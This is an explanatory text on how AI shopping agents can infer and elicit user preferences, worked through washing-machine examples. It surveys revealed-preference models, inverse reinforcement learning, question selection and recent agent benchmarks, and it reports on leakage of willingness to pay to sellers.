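Suppose the coefficients are −0.01 per euro and 0.05 per quality point. An extra euro lowers the utility by 0.01 and an extra point raises it by 0.05, so one point makes up for 5 euros. The trade-off rate is therefore the ratio of the two coefficients, ignoring the minus sign: 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 euros per point. For the three washing machines, the model gives:

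| Machine | Utility | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01 × 350 + 0.05 × 60 = −0.50 | 71% |
| B | −0.01 × 550 + 0.05 × 80 = −1.50 | 26% |
| C | −0.01 × 800 + 0.05 × 85 = −3.75 | 3% |

Each extra point B has over A costs 10 euros but is worth 5 euros to this user, so the user is more likely to choose A. If B's price fell to 450 euros, each extra point would cost 5 euros, and the user would be equally likely to choose either.

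An analyst estimates the coefficients from the person's past choices. For any pair of coefficients, the model gives the probability of each choice the person made, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole history. A computer then searches for the pair that makes this product largest.

For example, suppose a user chose from this list three times and took A twice and B once. The coefficients above give this history a probability of 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.26, or about 0.13. A quality coefficient of 0.10, which would mean 10 euros per point, gives it a probability of about 0.10. The history is therefore only slightly more likely at 5 euros per point than at 10, and few people buy even three washing machines in a decade. Analysts therefore usually pool the choices of many customers, which gives a better estimate for the average customer than for the individual user.

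The size of the coefficients measures how consistently the user chooses what they want. If both coefficients were ten times as large, their ratio, which measures what the user wants, would still be 5 euros per point, but the user would choose A practically every time. Researchers have also fitted this model to the choices of AI agents to find out what weights the agents apply.

A known weakness of the model is that near-duplicates distort its probabilities. If the shop lists B in both white and black, the model raises the combined probability of the two from 26% to 41%, although few people who wanted A would switch to B because it came in a second colour. Lists full of almost identical products can therefore cause an agent to estimate the wrong coefficients.

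### From single purchases to sequences of actions

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and learns which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's actions to infer the reward function they seem to be pursuing. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates this method to revealed preference, since both infer preferences from behaviour.

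Suppose a user sorts flights by price, opens the two cheapest, sees that one leaves at five in the morning, and books the other for 30 euros more. The booking suggests that avoiding the early start was worth at least 30 euros to the user, and the earlier steps suggest that price was the user's first concern. A common model of such behaviour uses the same exponential rule as conditional logit, but the value of an action includes the value of what it leads to. For example, opening a page has value only because it may lead to a good flight.

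Two people with different reward functions can behave the same way, so an observer can't always infer what they want from their actions. The observer also needs a model of how people turn wants into actions, and any such model will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that inference which assumes people always choose perfectly is not robust to any such error, while inference which assumes noisy choices is robust to several kinds.

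None of these models is robust to even a slightly wrong discount factor, which expresses how much less a person values a reward for each step they have to wait. In the worst case, a tiny error can produce a reward function that has almost nothing to do with the true one. Someone who won't pay 250 euros more for a machine that saves 40 euros of electricity a year may not care about running costs, or may care but give little weight to savings eight years away. An agent that misjudges the user's patience will also misjudge how much they care about running costs, though in ordinary cases the error may be much smaller than the proven worst case.

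### What an order history leaves out

An order history records what the user bought, but usually not what they compared it with. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a supermarket with two packs of peanuts. One is cheap and contains extra peanuts but has dull packaging, and the other is expensive and flashy. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

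Freedman and colleagues then simulated robots with wrong assumptions about which options a person had considered. These errors usually did no harm, with a median loss of zero for every kind of mismatch they tested. The largest losses came when the person had missed the best option and had also considered some that the robot hadn't accounted for. These losses were about ten times as large as the worst losses when only one of those conditions held. A shopping agent can reduce the problem by saving the list it showed along with each purchase, although the list won't show whether the user read beyond the first few results.

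A tight budget has a similar effect. A student with 400 euros who buys A hasn't rejected B, because they couldn't afford it. Revealed preference compares a choice only with other affordable options, but the agent often doesn't know the budget. If it treats B as rejected, it will conclude that a test point is worth less than 10 euros to the student, and it may keep buying them cheap machines years after they find a well-paid job.

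Gift purchases reflect what the user thinks someone else would like, and a shared account mixes the tastes of a whole household. Habit can also make weak evidence look strong. Someone who has ordered the same detergent every month for five years may have compared detergents only once, but a simple logit model would treat those orders as sixty separate choices.

Sometimes the attributes themselves have always moved together. Suppose that in every list the user ever saw, each extra test point cost exactly 10 euros. All three of these pairs of coefficients then explain the user's choices equally well:

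| Per euro | Per quality point | Effect of one more point at 10 euros | Implied trade-off rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 euros per point |
| −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 5 euros per point |
| −0.02 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 7.50 euros per point |

The agent can work out that a point is worth less than 10 euros to this user, but more purchases of the same kind won't narrow that range. The user's choice during a sale that made quality unusually cheap would help narrow it, because the three pairs would then predict different choices.

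### When a choice might be a mistake

Even with a complete record of the options, an agent can't be sure that the user chose well. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. It would be silly to infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and missing them. Similarly, a user who keeps buying cheap machines that soon break may prefer cheap machines, or may keep underestimating how likely they are to break.

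Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer can't infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's errors. Even if the observer knew what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function would fit that behaviour, because for each one some planner would produce exactly those actions.

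Take Even, the user who weighed all four attributes equally and was best served by C. If Even buys C, at least four explanations fit:

- Even has those weights and chooses well.
- Even wants nothing at all and just happens to act this way.
- Even's only goal is to do exactly what Even does.
- Even wants high prices, bad test results, high emissions and frequent breakdowns, but always picks the worst option by that standard.

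These explanations predict the same purchases, but the agent's best order depends on which one is true. If Even chooses well, the agent should order C. If Even has the opposite goals and keeps failing to achieve them, the agent should order A, which scores lowest on Even's usual weights.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The absurd explanations are simple by this measure. A program that already describes Even's behaviour needs only a little more code to add that Even wants nothing. The explanation with opposite goals is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses the goals and the planner.

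They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of each human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to cover why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument, because Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal reasons rather than a proof. Critics have objected that the sensible explanation might itself be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, and that similar reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to find the laws of nature. Even if the critics are right, simplicity can't rule out the version with opposite goals. The observer therefore needs some assumption about what people want or how they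 err. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they can't be derived from observation alone.

### How modest assumptions help

Some of these assumptions are easy to make for washing machines. Almost everyone prefers a lower price and fewer breakdowns, all else being equal, and this is enough to rule out the version of Even who wants the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest.

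Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions of this kind: that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and that they are close to optimal. They simulated people moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged risks. Half of them also made random errors. The researchers inferred goals from this behaviour and measured how much reward someone could earn by pursuing them:

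| Assumption about how people plan | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| They always choose the best action | 67.0% |
| They choose better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Learned from the data, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned from the data, with no such start | 2.6% |

The version that did not assume people are close to optimal inferred goals that were almost worthless, yet it was the best at predicting what people would do in new grids. For people who planned optimally, it got 72% of their actions right, compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal. An agent that predicts purchases well may therefore still be wrong about what the user wants.

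Learning how people plan also made the results less accurate for people who chose perfectly, because the neural network did it only approximately. For these people, an exact calculation recovered goals worth 98% of the maximum, while the learned versions stayed below 90%. But the exact calculation assumed perfect choices, and it fell to 9% when people made random errors. These tests used simulated people on small grids, so the percentages are weak evidence about real shoppers.

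Assuming that people choose nearly optimally is less useful for inferring preferences from habits they may regret. A weekly order of crisps could mean that the user likes crisps or that they can't resist them, and the order history doesn't show which.

### Reading a taste across unrelated bookings

A language model can infer preferences from a user's history as text, without fitting coefficients. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MPT to test this. The model receives a user's earlier conversations and the accompanying tool calls, which are structured requests an agent sends to services such as a booking site. The user then makes a new request that leaves out a detail.

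In one example, a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, and now wants a flight. The user has never booked a flight through the agent or mentioned wanting to save money. To get full marks, the agent must infer that the user prefers cheap options and choose economy class.

MPT has 4,695 test cases based on 459 histories of about 15 sessions each. It covers five preferences: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity, energy-saving settings and doing things alone. The researchers built the histories from existing dialogue collections. They often added choices that contradicted the preference, but always fewer than those that supported it.

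The cases come in three types. In Recall, the missing value appears several times in the history, in Induction it appears once, and in Transfer it never appears, as in the flight example. Yoon and colleagues tested five language models with several ways of remembering the history. The scores below, from 0 to 100, are averages for requests that gave no other details. Wrong and missing values both lower the score.

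| What the model received | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Passages retrieved for the request | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Linked notes (A-MEM) | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| A checked hypothesis about the user (PREFINE) | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

Better notes helped a lot when the answer was in the history, but not when the model had to generalise. PREFINE, the researchers' own method, was the only method that beat the full history on Transfer. After each session, a model writes a hypothesis about the user's preferences, and a second step checks it against everything the user has done so far. If the hypothesis fails, the model revises it, up to five times.

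Most of the improvement came from the check. In a test with three of the models, hypotheses without any check or revision scored 21.5 on requests with no other details. Five rounds of revision without a check lowered the score to 13.4, while five rounds with a check raised it to 57.9.

Even so, PREFINE's Transfer scores are low. The best was 39.9, with GPT-5. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also assumes that someone who eats cheaply will want to fly economy. The 19 people the researchers surveyed mostly agreed on which options showed a preference for low or high cost, but a tall traveller might save on meals to pay for more legroom. A model that did not guess would lose marks on MPT, although a real user might prefer to be asked.

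### Rules from a short conversation

An agent can also start with a conversation and use later decisions to correct what it learned. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes one such system, CLIPR. It looks at a few sample tasks, asks the user about preferences that would affect them, and turns the answers into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

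CLIPR then applies the rules, and the user accepts or corrects each decision. If accuracy drops well below its usual level, the system may ask another question and propose a new rule. It keeps the change only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged, so one careless answer is less likely to make working rules worse.

Rules are easy for a user to read and correct, but they can lose detail. In an excerpt from the study, a user asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR turned this into a rule to avoid it after lunch.

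Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks with four language models and invented preference profiles. It chose the preferred option in 83.3%, 47.8% and 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.3%, 28.0% and 30.8% for models that knew nothing about the user. In a separate study, 30 people aged 18 to 30 answered up to five opening questions about food and drink. The researchers compared CLIPR with GATE, which keeps the conversation but doesn't turn it into rules, and CIPHER, which learns from continual corrections:

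| Tasks | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| New objects or settings | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's two-point lead over GATE on the new tasks was not statistically significant, so writing explicit rules may matter less there than having the conversation. CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay stable and that the user judges every decision. That could work for weekly groceries, but people buy a washing machine perhaps once in ten years, so the agent would get little feedback.

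### When a preference carries over

CLIPR's rules still worked on new tasks partly because the researchers had designed those tasks around the same seven preferences, such as hot or cold drinks and healthy or indulgent food. The results show that a rule can still apply when the objects and vocabulary change, but not that an agent can work out a preference that never came up in the conversation.

Exact trade-off rates, such as "5 euros per test point", usually don't carry over from washing machines to hotels. A broader tendency, such as taking the cheaper option unless the quality is much worse, can apply to both, depending on its cause. If the user is short of money, they will probably be careful about hotel prices too. If they bought a cheap washing machine because they don't care about washing machines, the agent can't infer anything about their hotel preferences from that purchase.

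Shah and colleagues point out that people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task, and so have different biases in each. Skalse and Abate show that even unlimited data from one environment may not guarantee good decisions in another, because reward functions that are indistinguishable in the first can lead to different actions in the second.

Energy-saving settings show how this can go wrong. MPT treats "eco mode" on an air conditioner, a heating system and a water heater as signs of one preference, which is reasonable as long as the agent only has to set another appliance. But eco mode usually saves money as well as energy, so a user who always switches it on may care about emissions, the electricity bill or both. If the agent orders washing machine C instead of B because of the eco-mode history, it could spend an extra 250 euros for a user who only wanted to save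 money.

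## Deciding which questions to ask

An agent that can't infer the user's weights from past purchases can ask about them. When it is choosing a washing machine, a question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change which machine it picks. Decision analysts measure this as the value of information, which is how much better the agent's choice is expected to be if it learns the answer first.

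### Three questions about one purchase

Suppose the agent knows that its user is Thrifty, Even or Practical, and thinks all three equally likely. It can then average each machine's scores:

| User | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Practical | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.450 | **0.627** | 0.550 |

With no further information, the agent should buy B, which has an expected score of 0.627. If it knew which user it had, it would buy A for Thrifty, C for Even and B for Practical, and the expected score would rise to 0.721. Asking questions can therefore raise the expected score by at most 0.094.

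A single yes-or-no question gains less, and the amount depends on the question:

| Question | Who says yes | Choice after yes | Choice after no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you take A instead of B to save 200 euros? | Thrifty | A | C | 0.683 |
| Would you pay 250 euros more for C than for B? | Even | C | B | 0.678 |
| Do you care about emissions at all? | Thrifty, Even | B | B | 0.627 |

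Asking only the question about emissions would not change the agent's choice. Someone who says no is Practical and should get B. Someone who says yes is Thrifty or Even, and B is still the best compromise between those two.

It can be useful as the first of two questions, though. If the user answers yes, asking about A and B would then identify the user as either Thrifty or Even. An agent that judges each question in isolation would miss this.

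### Learning from answers that may be wrong

People misread questions and change their minds, so an agent shouldn't treat an answer as certain. Bayesian elicitation allows for this. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each set of weights the user might have. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a user with those weights would give a particular answer. When the user answers, the agent multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. It uses these new probabilities to pick the next question, or stops if no question is worth asking.

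Suppose users answer in line with their weights 90% of the time, and this user says they would not take A instead of B. A user with the Thrifty weights would give that answer 10% of the time, and a user with the Even or Practical weights would give it 90% of the time. If each set of weights started with a probability of one third, Thrifty is now at 5%, and Even and Practical are at 47% each. C now leads B slightly, 0.655 to 0.650, so the agent should next ask whether the user would pay 250 euros more for C.

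Even occasional wrong answers make a question much less valuable. The question about A and B raises the expected score by 0.056 if every answer is correct, but by only 0.020 if one in ten is wrong. A plain question that people answer reliably can therefore be worth more than a cleverer one that confuses them. The calculation also assumes that the user has a preference to report, which isn't always true.

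### Choosing without probabilities

The prior can come from sources such as an order history or a survey of similar people, but an agent with a new user may have neither. Minimax regret is a rule that doesn't need a prior. For each set of weights the user might have, an option's regret is the best option's score under those weights minus its own. The agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In 2006, Craig Boutilier and colleagues based a method for choosing questions on this rule.

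Machine A's largest regret is 0.50, for Even, and machine C's is 0.40, for Thrifty. Machine B's is 0.15, so B is the best choice under this rule too.

The rule also works when the agent knows only a range. The earlier user who looks only at price and test score values a point at between 5 and 30 euros. C is never the best machine in this range. If a point is worth 5 euros, choosing B over A means paying 200 euros more for 20 points worth 100, so the user loses 100 euros. If a point is worth 30 euros, choosing A over B saves 200 euros but gives up 20 points worth 600, so the user loses 400 euros. The agent should therefore choose B, whose largest regret is 100 euros.

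Asking whether a point is worth more than 10 euros, the value at which A and B are equally good, reduces the largest regret to zero whatever the answer. Asking whether a point is worth more than 20 euros wouldn't help, because the agent would choose B either way. If the answer is yes, B is the better option, and if it is no, the range is 5 to 20 euros, where A's largest regret is 200 euros and B's is still 100. With more attributes, the agent may need several questions, and it can stop once the largest regret is too small to matter.

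Minimax regret and Bayesian methods can choose different options when some weights are much more likely than others. Suppose the order history gives an 80% chance that the user is Thrifty and 10% for each of the others. A Bayesian method then chooses A, which has the highest expected score (0.625, against 0.589 for B). Minimax regret still chooses B, because it doesn't use the probabilities and A would be a poor choice if the user were Even. That is sensible if the 80% is a guess, but it wastes good evidence if ten years of orders support the figure.

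The two methods can disagree even if all three users are equally likely, depending on how the agent measures losses. A difference of 0.1 is worth 64 euros to Thrifty but 180 euros to Even, because they give price different weights. In euros, the regrets are:

| User | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0 | 82 | 257 |
| Even | 900 | 275 | 0 |
| Practical | 351 | 0 | 126 |
| Largest | 900 | 275 | **257** |
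| Average | 417 | **119** | 128 |

B still has the smallest average loss, but C now has the smallest maximum loss. The question about emissions is now worth about 33 euros, because the agent would switch to C after a yes. So an agent can't tell whether a question is useless until it has decided how to compare a loss to Thrifty with a loss to Even. Measuring losses in euros lets the agent compare them with the cost of asking, but it gives more weight to the possibility that the user is willing to spend a lot.

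### A system that picks its own questions

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bayesian system that interviews investors and recommends a portfolio. The system keeps 200 "particles", each a possible set of weights with a probability attached. They serve the same purpose as the list of Thrifty, Even and Practical, but there are many more of them. After each answer, the system raises the probability of particles that fit the answer and lowers the probability of the others.

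GUIDE can ask a client to choose between two portfolios, to say which of two attributes matters more, or to say whether a limit is firm. The client can also write freely, and a language model turns the text into evidence about the weights on each attribute. For at least the first two turns, GUIDE looks for attributes that matter to the client but that GUIDE hasn't yet included, before refining the weights. A shopping agent would also benefit from looking for missing attributes first.

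To choose a question, GUIDE has every particle rank all the portfolios. If the rankings differ a lot, the client's preferences are still uncertain. GUIDE calculates how much each possible question would reduce this uncertainty on average, adjusts the results for factors such as how well that type of question has worked so far, and asks the question that scores best. It stops when the uncertainty has stayed low for several rounds. Before recommending a portfolio, it tries a few comparisons designed to overturn its choice, and resumes asking questions if one does.

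A question can reduce uncertainty about the ranking without improving the choice. Thrifty, Even and Practical each rank the three machines in a different order, and each question in the earlier table singles out one of these rankings. Before its adjustments, GUIDE would therefore give all three questions the same mark, a 0.92-bit reduction in uncertainty, although on the score scale the emissions question can't change the purchase. A system that works this way may also ask questions about the order of options that will never win.

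Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors, including an aggressive young saver and a cautious retiree, who chose among 75 portfolios. A language model answered for each investor according to hidden weights. The table shows the average regret over 50 runs for each investor, compared with two earlier methods and with a version of GUIDE that only refined the weights by asking about pairs of portfolios:

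| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, pairs only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

Almost all of the improvement came in the first five turns. After that the full system got worse, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to late questions disturbing estimates that were already good. They had switched off the stopping rule to compare the methods over 15 turns, and they argue that it would have ended the interview in time. Choosing from more types of question gave only a tiny advantage at turn 5, and the simpler version was better from turn 8 onwards.

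GUIDE also takes its prior from a survey of American investors, using rules such as "older investors have shorter time horizons". The prior seems to have helped less than the search for missing attributes. A version with the prior but no search started with a regret of 0.444, no better than the 0.442 of a version with neither. Adding the search lowered the starting regret to 0.279.

These results probably make GUIDE look better than it is. The simulated investors had additive preferences, as GUIDE assumes, and never lost patience. GUIDE also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the earlier methods used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Compared with ordinary language models that asked their own questions, GUIDE reached its lowest regret faster for two of the five investors and did about as well for the other three.

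An agent can also learn a good order for its questions without calculating probabilities. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started from written profiles of film fans. One model turned each profile into questions, from the general to the specific, and removed the answers from the profile one at a time. The researchers then trained a smaller model to ask the next question when given an incomplete profile. It learned to ask about genres before directors.

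This order makes for a natural conversation, but the training rewards the model for completing the profile, which a shopping agent doesn't need to do. If a user has already said that only price matters, asking the next most general question would waste time.

### Acting, asking or changing the request

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule that needs no probabilities or measures of regret:

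- Act if one option is best under every preference the user might have.
- Ask if suitable options exist but none is best in every case.
- Propose the smallest permitted change to the request if no option meets its conditions.

If the shop sold only B and D, the agent could order B without asking about weights, because B dominates D. Whether it should confirm before paying is a separate question. If the shop sold A, B and C, the agent would have to ask which kind of user it was serving. If the user wanted a machine for under 300 euros, no question about preferences would help, and the agent should suggest raising the limit to 350 euros.

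The rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. If the choice between two detergents depended on an unknown preference worth five cents, the rule would require the agent to ask, whereas an agent that weighed the value of information would pick either one. The rule's advantage is that a computer can check exactly whether an agent has followed it.

Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 paired tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting. In each pair, the model had enough information to act in one task and had to ask a question or propose a change in the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it could already have acted, so it got about 14% of those tasks wrong but less than 1% of the others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks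 where it could have acted.

On half of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.59% to 94.58% when the instructions spelled out what an answer had to contain, and to 97.59% when they also required evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. This suggests that a shopping agent should write down what it would buy for each kind of user before asking anything. If it would buy the same thing for all of them, it doesn't need to ask.

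An agent can correctly decide to ask a question but still ask one that isn't useful. With the original instructions, only 51% of GPT-6 Astra's responses had both the right decision and acceptable content, such as a question about the preference that mattered. That figure understates the model's ability, because the instructions didn't fully explain the format the checking program required. When the instructions stated the requirements explicitly, the figure rose to 94%.

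### Why the same models ask too little elsewhere

Agents that carry out tasks on a phone tend to make the opposite mistake. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The models could read a log of 3,051 past events in an invented user's life and could ask that user questions. If the user asks to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow, a model can find the restaurant in the log but has to ask how many people are coming.

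Each task had an average of 0.89 details that only the user could supply, but the models asked the user only between 0.08 and 0.35 times per task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, obtained only about 44% of those details. It completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in just 47.7% of tasks. Between 23% and 40% of the things the models asked for were already in the log, irrelevant or repeated.

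Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed it, while others never noticed. One agent, asked to book a round trip without being given dates, kept the dates that the app had already filled in. Where they could, Ning and colleagues chose details that differed from such defaults, so accepting a default was more likely to fail in their test than in ordinary use.

When Claude Sonnet 5 was instructed to look for missing information and ask about it before starting, it obtained 85.0% of the missing details instead of 25.7%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. The instruction made the model ask more questions without making it better at telling which ones it needed.

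The two studies seem to contradict each other, and the choice of models can't explain it, because both tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more likely explanation is that missing information was easier to notice in one study than in the other. Li and colleagues gave the models a short problem that obviously lacked one piece of information, and a list of possible responses that included asking. The difficult part was working out that the missing piece didn't matter. In the phone task, there was no sign that anything was missing, and the agent could carry on because the form already had dates in it.

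Another result from the phone tasks supports this. When the user's preferred option was unavailable, the models asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. They seem to ask when they meet a visible obstacle, whether or not the answer would change their choice. An agent that hasn't considered emissions will meet few obstacles on a shop's website, so it may not ask whether the user cares about them.

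*ACCORD* (2026) adds that agents handle some missing preferences much better than others. It tested five older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on shopping and travel tasks with simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, scored between 0.80 and 0.88 out of 1 on preferences that the users hadn't mentioned. It did worse when a preference was impossible to satisfy and it had to find out what the user would accept instead.

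The lowest scores in shopping came from preferences that users discovered only when the agent showed them a product. For example, a runner may not know that shoes with carbon-fibre plates exist until the agent shows them a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 0.22 on such preferences. No direct question could have revealed them, so an agent sometimes learns more by showing two contrasting products than by asking what the user wants.

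No model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of cases. Telling the models to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't reliably help, and it made the weaker ones ask so many questions that they ran out of turns. With that instruction, the share of travel tasks that Llama 3.1 70B finished fell from 96% to 23%.

### What a question costs

Extra questions can make the agent perform worse as well as annoy the user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents in retail and air travel. The reward for each question was how much the answer raised the probability that the model gave to the customer's true goal. Not asking earned zero, so a question whose answer lowered that probability scored worse than not asking.

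Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them, and tasks took only 0.3 more steps on average. A larger model without this training asked about twice as many questions, and success was 23.0%, slightly lower than without questions. When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions in another test, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that irrelevant exchanges distract the agent from the task.

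None of these studies measures how annoying real people find the questions. Deng and colleagues name user fatigue as a drawback, and Ning and colleagues count unnecessary requests, but a simulated user can answer fifteen questions without giving up. How much a question bothers a user is therefore still a guess, and it varies between people.

For an expensive purchase, a rough estimate of a question's value is enough to decide whether to ask it. In the example with three equally likely users, the question about A and B is worth about 77 euros on average if users answer it correctly, and most people would spend ten seconds on it. For a packet of detergent, the best possible question may be worth a few cents. An agent that asks the same number of questions about every purchase will probably ask too few about washing machines and too many about detergent.

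One long instruction could also replace a series of questions. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* by Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), users describe their priorities once, in their own words, and a language model uses that description to search a large list of options. In one version, the model proposes weights and corrects them if the top-scoring option doesn't fit the description. In another, it picks the best option from each of several small random batches, then compares those winners.

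Jovine and colleagues tested the weighted version and the tournament version on flights, headphones and exam timetables, comparing the results with rankings by people who knew each task. The weighted version did best when a weighted sum could reproduce the person's ranking, and the tournament version was more reliable otherwise. Neither version can recover a preference the user forgot to mention, so the agent may still need to ask a question when the best option depends on such a preference.

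### What the seller can learn

A detailed description of the user creates a risk if the agent talks to sellers. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) studied whether such conversations reveal a buyer's willingness to pay, the highest price they would accept. A seller who knows this figure could charge each buyer that much.

In their experiment, one AI agent shopped for wireless headphones and another played the seller. Some buyer agents received a description of their user with no amount in it, for example a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive listening setup. Others received only a maximum budget, with strict orders to keep it secret. The researchers had assigned each description a willingness to pay between 50 and 500 dollars. A third model then read the conversation and estimated the figure:

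| What the buyer agent received | Rise in the estimate per extra dollar of willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| A description of the user | 1.00 dollars |
| The same, with personal details removed from the conversation | 0.93 dollars |
| A description without any words about money | 0.85 dollars |
| A secret budget | 0.21 dollars |

The agents with a secret budget revealed little about it. The model's average estimate was 111 dollars for a budget of 50 and 222 dollars for a budget of 500. The agents with a description of the user revealed much more, although nobody had told them a figure. Deleting every mention of the user's job and hobbies from the conversation made little difference, because the agents also shopped as that user would. The student's agent asked whether a better pair was worth another 40 dollars, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and didn't object to a price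 of 400.

Alavi and Nozari conclude that telling an agent to be discreet can't stop it from revealing this information, because doing its job well reveals it. The experiment is a weak guide to how much real shoppers would lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, which may have made the buyer's budget unusually easy to infer from its behaviour. The "true" amounts were the researchers' own judgement of what the buyers described would pay, and the estimates for three descriptions of a 300-dollar buyer ranged from 290 to 480 dollars. The seller also never used the estimates to raise a price.

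The experiment tested descriptions that users give in advance, but answers to an agent's questions could leak in the same way if they change how the agent talks to the seller. As one defence, Alavi and Nozari suggest an intermediary that turns the description into a generic query before any seller sees it. A shopping agent could go further and collect the price and specifications of every machine without explaining why, then apply the user's weights privately. The seller would still learn something from the final order, but only after quoting the price.

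## Preferences the user has not yet formed

Order histories and well-chosen questions help an agent most when the user already has a preference. Many psychologists think people often don't have one and instead work out what they want while choosing, partly based on the other options they see.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic uses a joke about three baseball umpires to describe how preferences form. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire's view, meaning that people form preferences when they are asked for them.

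### Two questions, two answers

If people simply reported preferences they already had, two equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in 1973 on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 chance of 12 chips | 1 in 12 chance of 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 chance of 79 chips | 10 in 12 chance of 5 chips |

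Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. When players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments and designed new ones to discredit this result, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but those conditions don't apply to someone who buys a washing machine once in ten years.

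Slovic's explanation is that a question draws attention to whatever is measured in the same units as the answer, so people who have to name a price focus more on the amounts of money. When the prizes were items such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. Offered $1,600 in eighteen months or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

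A user may favor different options when asked "would you take B or C?" and "how much more would you pay for C?" If people judge appliances as they judge bets, the second question will make them give more weight to price. An agent that asks only one of these questions will get a clear answer and no sign that the other might have produced a different one.

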